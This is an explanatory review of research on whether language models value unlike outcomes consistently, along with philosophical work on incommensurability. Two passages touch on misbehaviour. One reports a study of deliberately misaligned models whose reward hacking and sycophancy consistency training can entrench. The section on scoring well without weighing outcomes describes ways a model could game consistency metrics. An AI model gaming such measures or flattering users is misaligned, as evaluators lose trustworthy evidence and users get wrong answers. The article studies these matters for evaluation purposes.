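The bigger difficulty is that a new story can change the facts as well as the wording. In one healthcare story a patient might refuse a blood test, and in another a patient with a dangerous infection might refuse to isolate. A model could reasonably favour self-direction in the first and security in the second. The scores therefore include some sensible responses to different situations, and so do the differences between fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose pleasure over competing values 28% of the time overall but 49% in healthcare, where a patient's comfort is often at stake.

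### Doctors' dilemmas

Models were much steadier when researchers wrote out the whole case. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Two doctors had reviewed every case.

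Each model answered each case ten times at temperature 1, which allows its answers to vary. For 11 of the 12 models, all ten recommendations were the same in at least half of the cases. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The models were this consistent even though, in 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of a panel of 25 doctors.

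The researchers then reworded the value-related parts of each case and retested three of the models. The table shows how often the recommendation changed.

| Change to the case | Recommendations that changed |
|---|---|
| None (retest) | 3% |
| Paraphrase, with 20% to 100% of the words changed | under 9% |
| Ethical considerations reversed | 23% |

The last row matters as much as the second because a model that always recommended the first treatment in the textbook would give the same answer however the case was worded, but would also ignore a change in what the patient wanted. These models responded more to changes in substance than to changes in wording, but they still kept the same recommendation in 77% of the reversed cases, perhaps because the medical facts still favoured it.

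Removing the instruction to choose made little difference either. About 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options, whereas GPT-4o's ranking of countries had disappeared once it could answer "No preference". This may be because a doctor, unlike someone asked to rank nationalities, has to recommend something.

The level of detail could also explain the contrast. A case history states who is deciding, what the options are, what the patient wants and why the decision can't wait. The model has to infer most of this when the question is about 600 Christians and 500 Muslims, and a small change in wording can change how it interprets the question. No experiment here varied the amount of detail alone, so this explanation remains a guess. Chandak and colleagues also always had the models act as an experienced physician, so their study does not show whether the models would make the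 same recommendations in a news article or a school essay.

Even when the models' recommendations were steady, the values behind them were hard to identify. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to four principles, including patient autonomy and the avoidance of harm. The estimates relied on labels for which principles each recommendation promoted or violated. When other doctors relabelled the cases, the top principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only 2. Both analyses used the same model decisions, so the differences came entirely from how people interpreted those decisions.

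### What a valuation has to survive

Repeating a question reduces the error from random variation in a model's answers, but not the error from the choice of wording. Suppose that a model's ratio for the wetland and the theatre typically varies by a factor of 1.3 between repeats of the same question, and by a factor of 1.5 between wordings. After 1,000 repeats of a single wording, the result would still typically be off by a factor of 1.5. Asking ten different wordings once each would reduce the typical error to a factor of about 1.2.

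Averaging results across wordings helps only if they are all versions of the same question. "Which news would you rather hear?" and "Whom would you save?" are different questions, so the average of their results doesn't answer either one. Before varying the wording, researchers therefore have to specify who decides, what happens to the option not chosen, and whose values should count. Offering a neutral option in a separate run can show whether the model would express a preference without being forced to.

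A valuation reflects the model rather than one prompt if it stays consistent when researchers repeat the question, paraphrase it, translate it and place it in different tasks. It should also change when the facts change. If a wetland would take one year to restore instead of fifty, losing it should count for less, and a model that gives the same ratio between that loss and another harm or benefit in both cases is probably not weighing the loss.

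By this standard, the evidence supports some broad orderings, such as preferring a cure for a disease to a nuclear war, but not precise exchange rates between lives. How stable a valuation needs to be depends on the decision. If a model values the wetland at between 5 and 12 theatres, depending on the prompt, it will consistently favour a flood scheme that saves the wetland but sacrifices 3 theatres, and oppose one that sacrifices 20. If the scheme sacrifices 8, the model's answer will depend on the prompt.

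## Why frontier models struggle and what makes them more consistent

A model may value a wetland as much as 5 theatres in one answer and as much as 12 in another. At least five explanations are plausible, and each predicts a different pattern of contradictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Random error between outcomes of nearly equal value | Contradictions occur mostly on close pairs, and averaging enough answers removes them |
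| Bias from the answer format | Contradictions disappear when researchers control for the order, labels and number of options |
| No common scale, so the model works out each valuation afresh | Steady answers to one question still conflict with steady answers to another about the same outcomes |
| Several conflicting sets of values, learned from many writers | The choices split into a few orders, each free of loops |
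| Too little deliberation | Contradictions become rarer when the model reasons before it answers |

More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### Noise and the answer format

Random error causes some contradictions, but not all. In the price study by Ford and colleagues, five of the six models contradicted themselves by more than noise could explain, even after averaging. In open models, Chawla and colleagues found loops that noise around a single ranking would almost never produce.

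The effect of the answer format depends on how close the options are. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and risk, and answer with a single letter. When one investment had a higher return and a lower risk, every model got the maximum score for preferring it. Loops in their preferences were also rare. On a scale where 1 means no loops, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857 and the other 11 models scored at least 0.957.

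The results were very different when both options were the same investment. A model with no bias toward either letter would pick each half the time and score 1, but nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. This bias wouldn't lose an investor money when the options are identical, but it could decide the answer when a wetland and a clinic are nearly equal in value.

Buchanan and Foster also added a third investment that was clearly worse than one already on the list. This should not change the odds between the original two, but it often did. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. They conclude that a model's order of preference is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not. This is a problem for Bradley-Terry scales, which use those odds to calculate the distances between outcomes. If a council adds a smaller clinic to the list, for example, a model might still prefer the wetland to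 the original clinic but choose it 60% of the time instead of 80%.

Some of the low scores may simply reflect decisiveness, because a more decisive model starts with larger log-odds, which have more room to shift. Among the seven open models, Gemma 4 31B responded most sharply to differences in return and had the lowest score with the extra option. Llama 3.1 8B responded least and had the highest score, and the five models in between follow nearly the same pattern.

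Format can't be the whole explanation either. Chawla and colleagues still found loops when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, and the models in the price study typed a number instead of picking a letter.

### Whether a model has a common scale

People often form a preference only when someone asks for it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a classic sign of this, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher. Model judges also give scores that conflict with their choices. The paper argues that some of this variation is reasonable, because different questions bring different considerations to mind. It distinguishes this variation from answers that change with the order of the options and from answers with no preference behind them.

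The price study fits this explanation well, since maximum prices and direct comparisons implied different values. The effects of rewording fit it too.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but each scale covered only one subject, such as animals or religion. This doesn't show that models weigh harms and benefits consistently across subjects, because a model with a separate, unrelated scale for each subject would do just as well.

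Evidence from inside models suggests that their preferences have something in common across subjects. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted a scale to its choices among thousands of tasks. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to estimate each task's position on the scale. For new tasks, the estimates correlated with the fitted values at 0.87. When they left a whole topic, such as coding or fiction, out of the training, the correlation was still 0.83.

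The researchers also changed the activity directly. Adding the pattern to one task and subtracting it from the other raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random pattern of the same size had no effect, so the original pattern helps determine the choice.

But the signal depends on context. The probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones when the model played its usual role of assistant, but the order reversed when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. A model could therefore use one internal signal for every kind of outcome and still value the same outcome differently from one prompt to the next.

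This suggests that models probably have something resembling a common scale. More plausibly than having none, they work out values afresh in each context and express them through a partly shared signal. This is still a conjecture for losses such as wetlands and clinics, because Gilg and colleagues studied which tasks a model prefers, not which losses it rates as worse.

### Several sets of values in one model

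Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". Its training text comes from millions of authors who disagree, and its later training often draws on ratings from many people. The loops would then come from mixing viewpoints that are each consistent on their own.

People's choices about whom a runaway car should hit are an example of such a mixture. The researchers fitted their model to human answers and found three main rankings. The one with the most weight (59%) favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors, executives and other people of high status. A single average ranking would hide this disagreement. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the human one with the most weight, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

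Other models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about the car required about 4.9 orders, close to the maximum of five that the researchers allowed. In their tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orders reliably and did worse with five. The result could mean that the model has many points of view, or that the extra orders are fitting something else.

The same pattern appears where values can't be the cause. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed unreliable on the population of Denver. Of the sets of three cities that included Denver, 13.8% broke strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all sets.

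There is good evidence that several orders describe some models' choices better than one. It is still conjecture that these orders are sets of values and that they come from different writers. The loops could also come from correlated errors, or from a habit of comparing different pairs on different features. One test would be to ask a model for many choices within a single conversation. If the model adopts one point of view per conversation, the choices within each conversation should fit a single order, even if choices from different conversations do not.

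### Reasoning before answering

The clearest evidence that deliberation helps comes from choices between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on gambles such as a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They reversed the order of the options and described the same gambles as gains or as losses.

The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made nearly the same choices regardless of order or description. Their choices correlated at 0.86 or more with a rule of always taking the higher expected payoff. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were much more sensitive to order and description, and their choices correlated with the rule at below 0.5. People's choices correlated with the rule at only 0.14, but were less sensitive to order and description than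 those of the conversational models.

Some open models come in both conversational and reasoning versions, which allows a closer comparison. The conversational group included an ordinary version of Qwen2.5 7B, and the reasoning group included a version trained for mathematics. Ge and colleagues suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference between the groups.

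Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to the rule, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The researchers suggest that a model without the right training may only produce more words when asked to explain.

The study used only three basic pairs of gambles. Arithmetic can show which gamble in each pair has the higher expected payoff, but not whether a wetland matters more than a clinic. When the researchers replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so that the models had to estimate the odds themselves, most of the open reasoning models moved much further from the rule. Reasoning may therefore help less when a model first has to work out the quantities involved, as it would with a wetland.

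Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *VALCON* a large gap between reasoning and ordinary models on questions about values. They gave each model a principle, such as one about physical safety, and told it to write a short exchange that either followed or violated the principle. They then cleared the conversation and asked the same model to judge the exchange. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next 80B gave the intended verdict for 98.91% of its own cases, compared with 71.04% for the ordinary version.

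Most of that gap probably has little to do with contradictory values. The paper also reports that the ordinary model scored 63.04% when both kinds of case were weighted equally, and that 39% of the cases were meant to be violations. These figures imply that the model gave the intended verdict for more than 99% of the cases meant to follow the principle, but for only about 26% of those meant to violate it.

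An audit of 200 mismatches from the benchmark points to the reason. Reviewers found that the model had not written the kind of case it was told to write in 164 of them. It had written the right kind of case and then misjudged it in only 30. The ordinary version of Qwen3-Next may often have written something harmless when told to write a violation, and then correctly judged it harmless.

Other results are mixed. Reasoning made dips rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models that Ajayi and colleagues tested, but more common in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether replies met each of several requirements. Reasoning made the verdicts more accurate but not always more stable. The evidence suggests that too little deliberation is one cause of inconsistency in some tasks, especially those that a calculation can settle.

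### Competence and rewording

If more competent models were reliably more consistent, inconsistency might disappear as models improve. The AI researcher Caspar Oesterheld tested whether they are, using critiques of arguments on conceptual topics such as philosophy. He made 398 slightly reworded versions, checked each himself, and had 32 models rate the originals and the rewordings. He compared each model's inconsistency with how often it ranked the critiques wrongly.

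Measuring the inconsistency takes some care, because two averages will differ by chance even if the rewording has no effect. Suppose a model's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically vary by 0.2 between repeats. With 20 ratings of each version, the two averages will typically differ by about 0.06. Squaring the difference turns every such gap into apparent inconsistency, so a noisy model would look worse than it is. Oesterheld subtracts the amount that noise contributes on average:

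D = (x̄ − ȳ)² − (s_x² + s_y²)/n,

where x̄ and ȳ are the average ratings of the two versions, s_x² and s_y² are the variances of the individual ratings, and n is the number of ratings of each version. In the example, the subtraction is (0.04 + 0.04)/20 = 0.004, which is the square of 0.06. D can be negative for a single pair, but it is right on average.

He then divides by the variance of the model's ratings across all the critiques. Without this step, a model that rated everything between 0.4 and 0.5 would seem very consistent simply because its ratings could never differ by more than 0.1.

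Models that ranked the critiques better were also more consistent, but the correlation was only 0.38, so competence would account for about 14% of the variation in consistency. This correlation excludes one version of Qwen3 30B, which was about ten times as inconsistent as the next least consistent model. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance. A rank correlation, which a single extreme value affects much less, hardly changes (0.36 without the model and 0.35 with it). The relationship is therefore probably real but weak, with clear exceptions such as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that was among the most consistent.

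A second experiment is more relevant to remedies because it varied the prompt and temperature while keeping the model the same. Oesterheld tried 116 combinations on GPT-5 Nano to see whether those that made it more accurate also made it more consistent. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.24, but both measurements were so noisy that the true correlation could be stronger. Across 105 combinations on Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was 0.03, though Anthropic retired that model before he could finish collecting the data.

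A colleague who shared the results on LessWrong reports, without giving figures, that in their own work more capable models are clearly more consistent when a question is reworded. The colleague also found surprisingly low consistency between answers to which of two things has more of some quality and answers to which has less. A council might run into the same problem if one official asks a model which of two losses is worse and another asks which is easier to accept.

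### Averaging answers and using one stated scale

The simplest remedy is to average repeated answers. Averaging sixteen reduces random error to a quarter of its size. Wang and colleagues also cut contradictions sharply by combining results from both orders of the options and using finer-grained detail from the judges' probabilities.

However, averaging doesn't remove a steady conflict between answers to two kinds of question, and it can make a loop clearer. If a model draws on three sets of values equally often, and their majority choices form a loop, a few answers per pair may hide the loop by chance, but a thousand would show it plainly.

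A more thorough remedy, proposed by QURI, is to store one value per outcome and calculate every ratio from those values. With the theatre's value fixed at 1, 30 outcomes require 29 numbers, whereas comparing every pair requires 435.

The drawback is that a single bad number spoils every ratio that uses it, and there is nothing to reveal the mistake. Suppose each ratio judgement is typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the model compares every outcome only with the theatre, the ratio between two other outcomes combines two errors and is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. If it instead answers all 435 questions, and a scale is fitted by averaging the logarithms, the typical error in a ratio is

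√(2/30) × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.10,

or a factor of about 1.1. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they won't be if the model consistently overrates anything that mentions nature. But the extra questions would at least show how large the contradictions were before the fit removed them.

An easier check is to ask the model for the scale twice, once with the theatre as the unit and once with the clinic. If the ratio between the wetland and the playground differs between the two scales, the numbers depend on the choice of unit.

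### Showing a model its contradictions

A user could also show the model that its answers of 4, 3 and 5 conflict and ask it to revise them. There appears to be no published test of this on different kinds of harm, so we don't know whether it helps. The arithmetic doesn't show which answer was wrong, so a model that tends to agree with users might change whichever number the user seems to doubt.

To test whether a model is reconsidering the losses or just responding to the user, researchers could present the same contradiction several times and vary which answer they single out. If the model always changes that answer, it is responding to the user. They could then ask the original questions again in new conversations, where the old contradiction may return because the model will not remember the revision. Keeping the revised scale in a file and using it for every later decision would avoid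 this, though the consistency would then come from the file.

### Training for consistency

In at least one area, changing the model has improved consistency more reliably than changing the prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues examined models that judge whether a reply breaks any rule in a set. A reply that breaks one rule also breaks any set containing that rule, so researchers can find contradictions in a model's judgments without knowing the right verdict.

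In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule. It found no violations when the rule was one of 57 from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave.

In nearly all the contradictions, models were more lenient when they had more rules to apply. Every model tested became less consistent as the number of rules grew. Further training and clearer rules improved consistency, but prompts that asked for structured reasoning did not reliably help. Models might similarly overlook some harms when weighing a long list of them at once, though the study did not test this.

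Wu and colleagues trained three small models to make their internal activity when handling their own text more like their activity when handling text from elsewhere. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy at recognising violations by 5.1 points for Qwen3 0.6B, 18.3 for Qwen3 1.7B and 3.7 for Llama 3 8B. But compared with a control that only weighted the two classes of case differently, the gain for Qwen3 1.7B was 0.3 points. These gains are also indirect evidence about consistency, because they measure how accurately a model recognises violations rather than how well its judgements match what it writes.

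Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a scale they had written, in which an investment's value is its return minus a penalty for risk. One version of the scale had almost no penalty and the other had a larger one. On new choices, the penalties implied by the model's answers were within 13% and 2% of the targets. Its score for treating identical options equally rose from 0.84 to 0.99 in both versions. But with the larger penalty, its choices formed slightly more loops than before, and an irrelevant third option affected them more. This kind of training needs a target scale, and for wetlands and clinics someone would first have to decide what that scale should be.

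Consistency training avoids that requirement by using the model's own answers as the target. An early paper, *Aligning with Logic* (2024), aimed to measure and improve transitivity and other kinds of consistency. But a model can also become more consistently wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) but more often increased sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem). Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

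Africa and Mani suggest that the training weakens behaviour that is already unstable and strengthens behaviour that is steady. If so, the training might remove a model's occasional preference for a theatre over a clinic but reinforce a consistent preference for buildings over wildlife.

### How to score well without weighing the outcomes

A model can also reach a high consistency score by avoiding the cases that would expose its contradictions. Qwen3 14B gave the intended verdict for 93.49% of its own cases in VALCON, but only 9.23% of those cases were meant to be violations. Answering that every case followed its principle would have scored 90.77%. When both kinds of case are weighted equally, Qwen3 14B's score falls to 67.55%, compared with 50% for always giving the same verdict.

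On a rating scale, a model can appear consistent by giving every critique nearly the same rating. Oesterheld penalises this by dividing by the variance of the ratings, but he points out that a model can then exploit the division by rating many critiques at exactly 0 or 1, which makes the variance large. Such crude ratings may also be easier to repeat when the wording changes. If researchers trained a model on this score, it might learn to give extreme ratings instead of considering the critiques more carefully.

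A model can pass even the strictest arithmetic test by applying a formula, such as valuing every loss by the number of people who use the place each year. If 60,000 people visit the theatre, 20,000 the clinic and 5,000 the wetland, losing the theatre is 3 times as bad as losing the clinic and 12 times as bad as losing the wetland. The ratios multiply correctly, stay the same in any wording or language, and rise whenever visitor numbers rise. But the formula leaves out what the clinic treats and what lives in the wetland.

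To catch this, researchers can keep the number of visitors fixed and change something else, such as whether the clinic is the only one within 50 miles. Ford and colleagues recommend comparing a model's valuations with people's as well.

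## Whether unlike outcomes can be put on one scale at all

Most tests so far check whether a single scale fits a model's answers, and the model fails if none does. This is fair only if the outcomes can be put on a single scale. Some philosophers doubt that the value of a wetland and the value of a clinic can be, and if they are right, some of the apparent contradictions in a model's answers are not mistakes.

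### No common unit, or no comparison

Ruth Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of philosophers' essays separates two ideas that often share a name. Two things are incommensurable if no single unit can measure both precisely, and incomparable if no comparison between them holds. Most philosophers take incomparability to mean that neither thing is better and the two are not equally good.

Things without a common unit can still be ranked. Beckerman and Pasek (1997), in *Plural Values and Environmental Valuation*, point out that someone can think Picasso was a better painter than Klee without having a unit to measure them in. So if wetlands and clinics are only incommensurable, meaning they lack a common unit, a model's answers need not include how many times worse one loss is, but its rankings still shouldn't be circular. Leaving the losses unranked would be justified only if they were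 incomparable, meaning they couldn't be ranked at all.

Chang adds that things can only be compared in some respect. Chalk and cheese seem impossible to compare until someone asks which makes the better housewarming gift. The question "Which loss is worse?" doesn't specify the respect, so a model might compare one pair by health and the next by beauty. Asking which loss would do residents more harm over the next 30 years would remove some of the difficulty, though probably not all.

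### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options are incomparable uses small improvements. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. The same argument works for losses:

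1. Losing the wetland is neither worse nor less bad than losing the clinic.
2. Losing a slightly richer wetland would be worse than losing this one.
3. Losing the richer wetland would still not be worse than losing the clinic.
4. So losing the wetland and losing the clinic are not equally bad. If they were, anything worse than one would be worse than the other.

The first step is the weak point, because a person may not know which loss is worse. Someone who can't tell which of two hills is taller still won't be able to tell after adding a stone to one of them, yet one hill may well be taller. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think "worse" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair.

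The argument still suggests a useful test for models. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders, and they read this as indifference. An exactly indifferent model should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" in both orders at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, it would not value $3,000 and the car equally, although it might only have a strong habit of answering "A".

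Chang accepts that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but denies that they are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and answers that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside the usual three. *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out her argument, starting with an imaginary, very bad composer called Talentlessi. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She then imagines Talentlessi improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Mozart. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo and Mozart must be comparable too.

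That principle about tiny steps is open to doubt. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. *Parity and Comparability* raises a concern about this part of Chang's case. The dispute matters little for testing models, because on either view a model could reasonably refuse both to rank two losses and to call them equal.

### Whether every choice sets a price

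One objection to this is that a council has to act. If it saves the wetland and closes the clinic, it has traded one for the other, whether or not the two can be put on one scale. A reader made a similar point in reply to McCay's forum post *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, which argues that incommensurability may be an obstacle to AI safety. The reader argued that every action has some chance of trading off such values, so anyone who took incommensurability seriously could never act.

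The conclusion doesn't follow, because a council with no preference between two options may pick either, and one choice doesn't commit it to a fixed trade-off between them. The objection is much stronger when the council makes several choices. Suppose it gives up a clinic in the north to save 5 hectares of wetland, and gives up 20 hectares in the south to save a clinic. If it had made the opposite choice both times, it would have the same number of clinics and 15 more hectares. Its pair of choices is a mistake even if hectares and clinics have no common unit, provided that a clinic or a hectare counts the same in both places.

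Looping preferences can also cost money, through what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the council prefers a wetland grant to a clinic grant, a clinic grant to a theatre grant, and a theatre grant to a wetland grant. It starts with the wetland grant and pays a trader £1,000 to swap it for the theatre grant, which it prefers. It then pays £1,000 to swap the theatre grant for the clinic grant, and another £1,000 to swap that for the wetland grant. It now has the grant it started with and £3,000 less.

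A council that finds the grants incomparable could lose money in a similar way. Suppose it has no preference between the wetland grant and either of two clinic grants, one £1,000 larger than the other. It could swap the larger clinic grant for the wetland grant, then swap the wetland grant for the smaller clinic grant, and end up £1,000 worse off.

The looping council preferred every trade it made, but this council could have refused either trade without going against its preferences. A council with incomplete preferences can therefore avoid being exploited by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. After trading the larger clinic grant for the wetland grant, it would refuse to trade that for the smaller clinic grant.

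The rule requires a record of what the model gave up earlier. A language model that receives each offer in a new conversation has no such record, so its user would have to keep one. A fixed scale doesn't require this, which is a practical reason to use one even if it doesn't measure anything real.

### The dispute over pricing nature

In the 1990s the journal *Environmental Values* published a special issue criticising surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature. Officials wanted such figures for cost-benefit analysis. In their reply, Beckerman and Pasek accept some points from both sides.

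Many people refuse to put a price on environmental damage. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Beckerman and Pasek quote, reported that in some surveys up to half of respondents became very angry when asked how much they would accept in return for it, and saw the question as an offer of a bribe.

Raz took a similar refusal, to exchange a friendship for money, as a sign that the two are incomparable. Chang disagrees in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, because people who refuse might be comparing the two and judging friendship to be far better.

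Another of Raz's examples suggests that people may object to an exchange rather than to the loss it involves. A man would insult his wife by taking money to stay away from her for a month, but not by taking a well-paid job that kept him away just as long. She loses his company for a month in both cases. So a model that answers two questions about the same loss differently may be responding to a real difference in what the exchange means.

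Beckerman and Pasek make their own case with Canova's sculpture *The Three Graces*. If a tourist smashed it and willingly paid £8 million, more than its last market price, most people would still feel that the country had lost something, because £8 million worth of cars can't replace it. Beckerman and Pasek see no good argument that nature has a unique moral status, but they accept that people value some of it partly out of duty to others, including future generations, and that a price can't capture this.

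They are just as critical of the usual alternative, public debate. Debating whether a scientific theory is true doesn't take money away from hospitals, but protecting a forest can. A community might vote for a costly tunnel to keep a motorway out of its neighbourhood, and a month later have to vote on saving a forest with less money left. The people who would enjoy the forest can organise, while those who would bear the cost are scattered and don't know who they are, though cost-benefit analysis at least counts them.

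A price can therefore be a useful rule for sharing out money, even if it doesn't measure what nature is worth. A council could agree to spend up to £9 million per wetland without believing that £9 million worth of cars would make up for losing a wetland. It would want a model to apply that figure consistently, but the model's consistency wouldn't be evidence that the value of wetlands and cars can be measured in the same unit.

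### Conflict that forced choices hide

A person may refuse to choose because nothing much is at stake, or because a great deal is at stake on both sides. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, built a mathematical model of a person who has several priorities and can't always settle conflicts between them. Their model adds up the weighted reasons for each option separately. If s₊ is the total for the first option and s₋ the total for the second, then

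r = s₊ + s₋ and κ = s₊ − s₋,

where r is how much is at stake and κ is how far the reasons favour the first option. The person is indifferent if r is below some threshold. If r is above it but κ is small relative to r, the person is in conflict.

For example, suppose the reasons to save a wetland total 0.40 and the reasons to save a clinic total 0.35, while the only reason to prefer one park bench to another has a weight of 0.05. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model predicts the same win rate for both, 62% at the noise level Flanigan and Si used. The fitted scale therefore can't distinguish a painful dilemma from a trivial choice. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are the special case in which indifference and conflict never occur.

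To find out how much this matters, they simulated people with five priorities who had to choose between candidates for some benefit. When a simulated person was undecided, one of three habits determined their choice. A program then estimated the person's priorities as if every answer followed the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the value lost by following those estimates, as a share of what was at stake.

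| How the person chose when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that settled it | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Most decisions were nearly right, but the weights were much less accurate, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Forced choices may therefore be good enough for an ordinary decision but give a poor exchange rate between outcomes.

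Letting people report that they were undecided made the estimates more accurate. In one setting, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 with this option, on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.16 when the person had to choose every time, even though those choices fitted the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the reasons are nearly balanced. Discarding these answers gave the largest error, 0.34. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard discards refusals in much the same way, though models may refuse for reasons other than indecision.

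These results come from simulated people who reported their indecision honestly. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might answer "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing. A language model trained to avoid controversy might do the same. But in interviews about who should receive a kidney, 18 of 20 people showed signs of real indecision, such as going back and forth or correcting themselves.

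Some priorities can't be expressed in pairwise choices. If a council wants two districts to share its losses equally, whether the next loss should fall on the north or the south depends on where the last one fell, and a question about a single pair leaves that out. Flanigan and Si show that such a priority can leave no trace in the data, and note that it can also produce loops. A loop can therefore come from a sensible aim that the question couldn't capture.

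### Whether AI systems can recognise a hard choice

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) argues that present AI agents can neither identify nor resolve choices between incomparable options. Wang calls such options incommensurable, as Raz does. His example of a hard choice is Sartre's student, who had to decide whether to fight the Nazis or stay with his elderly mother.

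Wang first claims that two methods engineers use to build agents with several aims both fail to identify hard choices. One method gives each aim a weight and adds up the scores, so any two options are either equal or one is better. The other lists every option that can't be improved on one aim without giving up something on another. That list can include obvious choices as well as hard ones. For example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it, since each is better in one respect.

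Wang's second claim is that an agent couldn't resolve a hard choice even if it recognised one. Flipping a coin wouldn't count, because Wang considers a choice resolved only if the agent comes to prefer one option through deliberation. Sartre's student, for example, might do this by deciding what sort of person to be. No known technology lets an AI system revise its own aims in that way, and Wang doubts that building such technology would be safe.

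The first claim is less convincing for language models, as Wang partly admits, because they predict text and may not be adding up scores for the options. A model can also easily write that a choice is hard. Wang replies that such a statement would be a prediction of what people say, and that no study has shown that a model can distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. A 50% win rate doesn't show this, because equality, uncertainty and incomparability could each produce that result.

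Making one of two losses slightly worse could separate some of these cases. If a model treats the losses as equal, the change should settle its choice, so a model that still declines to choose doesn't treat them as equal. It may still be uncertain, because a model that doesn't know which loss is worse would also keep declining. On that point, Wang is right that choices alone are not enough.

He also suggests a remedy, which he has not tested. An agent could hold several reasonable sets of weights and prefer one option to another only when every set ranks it higher. This would also prevent the loops that can come from mixing several rankings, because if the wetland is above the clinic and the clinic is above the theatre in every ranking, the wetland is also above the theatre in every ranking. But the agent would often have no answer.

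### What would still count as a contradiction

On all of these views, a model that is free to decline but still states preferences that form a loop has made a mistake, unless it has an aim that the question left out. A model has also made a mistake if it prefers the worse of two versions of the same outcome, or makes trades like the council's in the north and south. Exact ratios must also multiply correctly. A model that answers 4, 3 and 5 has treated the three losses as having a common unit, so incommensurability can't explain why the third ratio is 5 instead of 12.

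Loops in forced choices are weaker evidence. Suppose a model prefers a better wetland restoration to a modest one, treats both as incomparable with a new clinic, and picks at random when forced to choose. A quarter of the time, it will pick the modest restoration over the clinic and the clinic over the better restoration, which makes a loop. Some of the monotonicity failures in the ladder study could have arisen this way. Repeating the test with "neither" as a possible answer would show how many remain.

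Allowing ties wouldn't help with the opening example, because the model put all three losses in a clear order. In closer cases, a tie could mean either that two losses are equal or that the model can't rank them. Researchers would need to offer "equal" and "can't rank" as separate answers, or follow each tie by making one loss slightly smaller and asking again.

Using ranges would make more difference. Suppose the model gives each of its three ratios as a range, from the original answer divided by some factor to the original answer multiplied by the same factor. The table shows which values of the wetland fit all three ranges, and what those values imply for the flood scheme that saves the wetland but loses eight theatres.

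| Factor | Value of the wetland, in theatres | Flood scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No value fits | The ranges contradict each other |
| 1.5 | 5.3 to 7.5 | Not worthwhile |
| 2 | 3 to 10 | Undecided |

A factor of 1.5 removes the contradiction and still gives the council an answer. With a factor of 2, the model can't decide on this scheme, but it could still approve a scheme that loses two theatres and reject one that loses eleven.

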